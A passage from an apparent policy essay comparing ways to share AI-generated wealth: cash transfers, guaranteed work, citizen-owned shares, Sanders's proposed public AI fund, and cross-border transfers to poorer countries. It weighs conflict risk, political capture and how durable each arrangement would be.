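The proposals so far combine a few basic designs. The table shows what the evidence on conflict suggests about each, though several entries are inferences from programmes in much poorer countries.

| Design | Cost of joining a fight | Exposure to seizure | Likely opponents | Fairness disputes | Ease of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal cash | Rises only if fighters can lose the payment | Hard for gangs to stop at source; open to whoever controls the budget | Taxpayers who lose more than they get | Who counts as "everyone"; equal pay for unequal losses | Easy to cut, or to let inflation erode |
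| Targeted compensation | Rises if people must attend training or stay in the country | Officials can favour friends | Workers just outside the rules | Severe, since someone must decide who lost a job to AI | Easiest, because recipients are few |
| Individually owned capital | Hardly changes unless the state can confiscate shares | Hard to rob; open to whoever controls the share register | Existing shareholders | People who sold early, newborns, immigrants | Hard, because cuts look like theft |
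| Local grants near data centres | Hardly changes | Mayors and contractors can take a cut | Neighbouring towns; people who want no data centre at all | Where to draw the boundary | Easy once the company has its permits |
| Guaranteed work | Rises most, because people must turn up to be paid | Officials can claim wages for workers who don't exist | Employers who would have to raise pay | Who gets the good jobs | Fairly easy, though workers may strike |

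Guaranteed work is the design that gives people the most to lose by fighting, but transformative AI would undermine it. India's programme could offer useful manual jobs at the minimum wage. If machines could dig the same ditch for less, the government would be paying people for work that nobody needed them to do. Some might still value having somewhere to go, while others would find the work humiliating. Care for children and old people might be an exception, if families preferred a human to do it.

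Local grants could give residents about as much as Sanders promises, at a tiny fraction of the total cost. A company that gave $10 million a year to a town of 10,000 people would be paying $1,000 per resident. Such grants would have to overcome widespread local opposition. In an early 2026 survey of 1,330 citizens, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49 percent opposed a new data centre in their area and 21 percent supported one. But a neighbouring town might get nothing despite having the same power lines and noise. In Peru, arguments over which places deserved the mining money were part of the conflict.

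These weaknesses matter more in some countries than others. Where armed groups are recruiting, it matters a great deal what people would lose by joining, so there is a strong case for paid work despite its cost. In a peaceful democracy, the bigger dangers are that politicians will fight over the money or take it away, and individually owned shares protect better against both.

### Sharing ownership before incomes diverge

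Predistribution means changing who earns income, for example through education or wider ownership, instead of taxing the winners afterwards. Its supporters think this is easier to sustain, because a government that waits until AI profits arrive will have to take money from owners who have become richer and better able to resist. If citizens already own shares, the profits go to them directly.

Education is the traditional way to do this, but it works less well as the labour share falls. If the average person earns 60 from work and 40 from capital, training that takes someone from half the average wage to the average adds 30 to their income. If the split were 5 from work and 95 from capital, the same training would add only 2.5. The Verasight respondents who chose retraining may be right about the next few years, but under transformative AI, retraining would do little for most people's incomes.

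Ownership, by contrast, becomes more valuable as capital's share of income grows. It also works as insurance, because the public's shares pay the most if AI replaces a great many workers and makes its owners very rich, which is when people most need the money. If AI disappoints, the shares pay little, but most people still have their jobs.

A fund that holds shares only in AI companies may not insure people against losing their jobs to AI. AI could put people out of work without making these companies profitable, because competition might force them to sell at cost. Most of the gain would then go to their customers as cheaper goods and services, and the fund would be worth little. A fund that also held shares in the companies using AI might do better.

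A government that buys shares early at the market price profits only if AI does better than investors expect, because the price already reflects their expectations. Free shares avoid this problem, but somebody has to give them up. A compulsory transfer will make enemies among the owners, and voluntary donations are likely to stay small.

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank the options by how much control people get over the capital itself. Under a UBI, citizens influence companies only by voting for the politicians who regulate them. A public wealth fund also gives the state shareholder votes to cast on everyone's behalf. Under UBC, citizens can cast those votes themselves. Trammell and Ho add an extreme option in which each citizen owns some valuable equipment and can shut it down with a "kill switch".

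The switch would bring back something like the power to strike. If a government stopped the dividend, a tenth of the population could turn off a tenth of the machines. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that implementing this badly would be immensely risky, and they offer it mainly to illustrate real control. For political conflict, the risks look greater than the benefits. A gang could threaten people until they used their switches, a hostile government could try to hack millions of them, and a movement that wanted to destroy AI would no longer need to attack a data centre. A right to vote the shares gives people less leverage but is much harder to use for coercion or sabotage.

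### When the state owns what it regulates

A government that owns half of the AI industry has a financial reason to regulate it lightly. If a new safety rule lowered AI share prices by 20 percent, it would also cost every American about $200 a year under Sanders's formula, and the companies would be sure to point this out. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would also have an incentive to keep the companies from ever failing. The bill bans the fund from bailing them out, but Congress could still do so with other money.

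Abdullahi (2026) notes in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* that even a small stake could create this conflict. The conflict might also explain why a company would offer a stake. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. If so, that insurance could be worth more to them than a 5 percent stake.

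Sanders wants the state's ownership to have the opposite effect. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and appoint representatives to each company's board, who could legally put worker welfare and public safety ahead of profit. With half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needed a majority, and it would need very little support from other shareholders to pass one. This power might make AI safer, but the commission would risk reducing the payments whenever it slowed a company down.

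The American Action Forum, a think tank, raises a different objection. American law already bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competing companies, because that person could make the companies stop competing. Federal representatives on every AI company's board would have the same goals. The bill forbids them to coordinate the companies' competitive conduct, but it is hard to see how a court could distinguish coordination from seven commissioners applying one policy at every company.

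Politicians would have a great deal to fight over. The president would choose the commissioners, four from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and three from lists supplied by the Speaker of the House. Up to four of the seven could belong to the same party, enough for a majority. The commissioners would have some independence, because the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But a party that won the presidency and Congress could still hope to eventually control half the votes in companies worth around $14 trillion.

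The payments would be even less secure. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year, but Congress would have to approve the spending and could put it into housing or health care instead of cheques. Nobody would own a share or have a right to a fixed sum. Alaska's politicians argue over their dividend every year, and Congress would have the same argument over up to $350 billion.

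Share prices would also make the payments uncertain. If prices halved, so would the maximum payment, and a family of four that had planned on $4,000 would get $2,000. The bill averages the fund's value over only one year, which does little to soften a crash. Sanders's office says that if AI companies lose value, the companies, not the federal government, will bear the loss. That is true in that the government would have paid nothing for the shares, but families would still receive less.

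Cameron (2026) argues in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that AI companies are too different from the industries behind funds like Norway's for the comparison to be useful. This is partly right, because a government with oil can invest the income in a range of industries so that its citizens no longer depend on oil alone, while a fund that can't readily sell its AI shares is stuck with one industry. However, selling those shares would make the fund weaker insurance, because a mixed portfolio rises less when AI does unexpectedly well.

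### Countries that own little AI

National funds leave out most of the people AI could put out of work. Sanders's bill would pay people in the United States, including some who lost nothing, but a call-centre worker in Manila who lost a job to an American company's software would get no share of the company's profits.

Measures of inequality can hide this loss. Growiec and colleagues point out that when AI income flows abroad, inequality within the country may fall even as the country gets poorer. Suppose a worker earns 20 and a local business owner earns 80. If a foreign AI company then takes 60 of the owner's income, both are left with 20. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, falls to zero, even though their combined income has dropped from 100 to 40.

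Small amounts of AI wealth could make a large difference in poor countries. Shared equally worldwide, Sanders's $350 billion would give each person about $43 a year. A household of five would receive about $213, slightly more than the payments that raised consumption in Niger. American voters would be unlikely to accept a cut from $1,000 to $43. But setting aside a twentieth of the payout would cost each of them about $51 and raise $17.5 billion a year, more than twice what USAID had been spending in sub-Saharan Africa.

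Governments could move the money across borders in several ways.

| Method | Who has to agree | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A levy on AI companies' sales in the importing country | The importing government | Companies may raise prices or leave |
| Buying shares in foreign AI companies | The importing government | It needs savings, and the companies' home state can freeze the shares |
| Donations under a Windfall Clause | The companies | Hard to enforce |
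| A share of the money from selling international permits for chips and robots | Most countries that could host AI | Needs a treaty and inspections |

A levy on sales is the easiest to start, because a country can impose it alone. Growiec and colleagues mention a plan that would base companies' contributions to a UBC fund on their domestic sales, so a company could not avoid the charge by moving its headquarters abroad. A country whose residents spent $1 billion a year on foreign AI could raise $100 million with a 10 percent levy. But residents might pay much of that through higher prices, and a country with a small market has little power to stop a company from leaving.

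The permit idea comes from a plan by Thomas Larsen and colleagues that Growiec and colleagues review. Countries would agree to cap the production of chips and robots, companies would bid for permits to build them, and the state would share the proceeds as a "Citizen's Dividend". The cap would give poorer countries bargaining power, because it would fail if companies could build data centres in countries that hadn't joined. The countries that wanted the cap would therefore have a reason to pay the others to join. This may be a more reliable basis for sharing than generosity, but it would last only while the countries being paid could still offer companies somewhere else to build.

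Recipients in poor countries would have no vote in the country that paid them, and the payments could end as suddenly as American aid did in 2025. A rich country could reduce this risk by transferring shares once to an international trustee instead of promising a new payment each year. A determined American government could still freeze the shares, because they would be in American companies under American law, but it could no longer end the payments just by failing to renew them.

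The other findings from fragile states also apply more directly here, because some recipients would live in the same places. Payments to bank accounts seem less likely to provoke attacks than public building projects announced months ahead. The results from Niger and Afghanistan suggest that areas near a border with foreign insurgents may need extra protection. Large transfers to local governments could cause disputes like Peru's, and large transfers to a national government with weak courts could strengthen its ruler, as oil money has done elsewhere.

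Paying people directly avoids some of those problems but creates others. A government that had no part in the payments might see them as a foreign attempt to win over its citizens, and could block the phone network or tax the money. Involving the government would give it a reason to cooperate, but would also let it exclude its opponents. An outside payer could publish the rules and let recipients complain to someone other than local officials, but if a ruler ignored the complaints, it could do little except stop paying. That would punish the recipients and, judging by what happened when USAID closed, might also lead to more violence.
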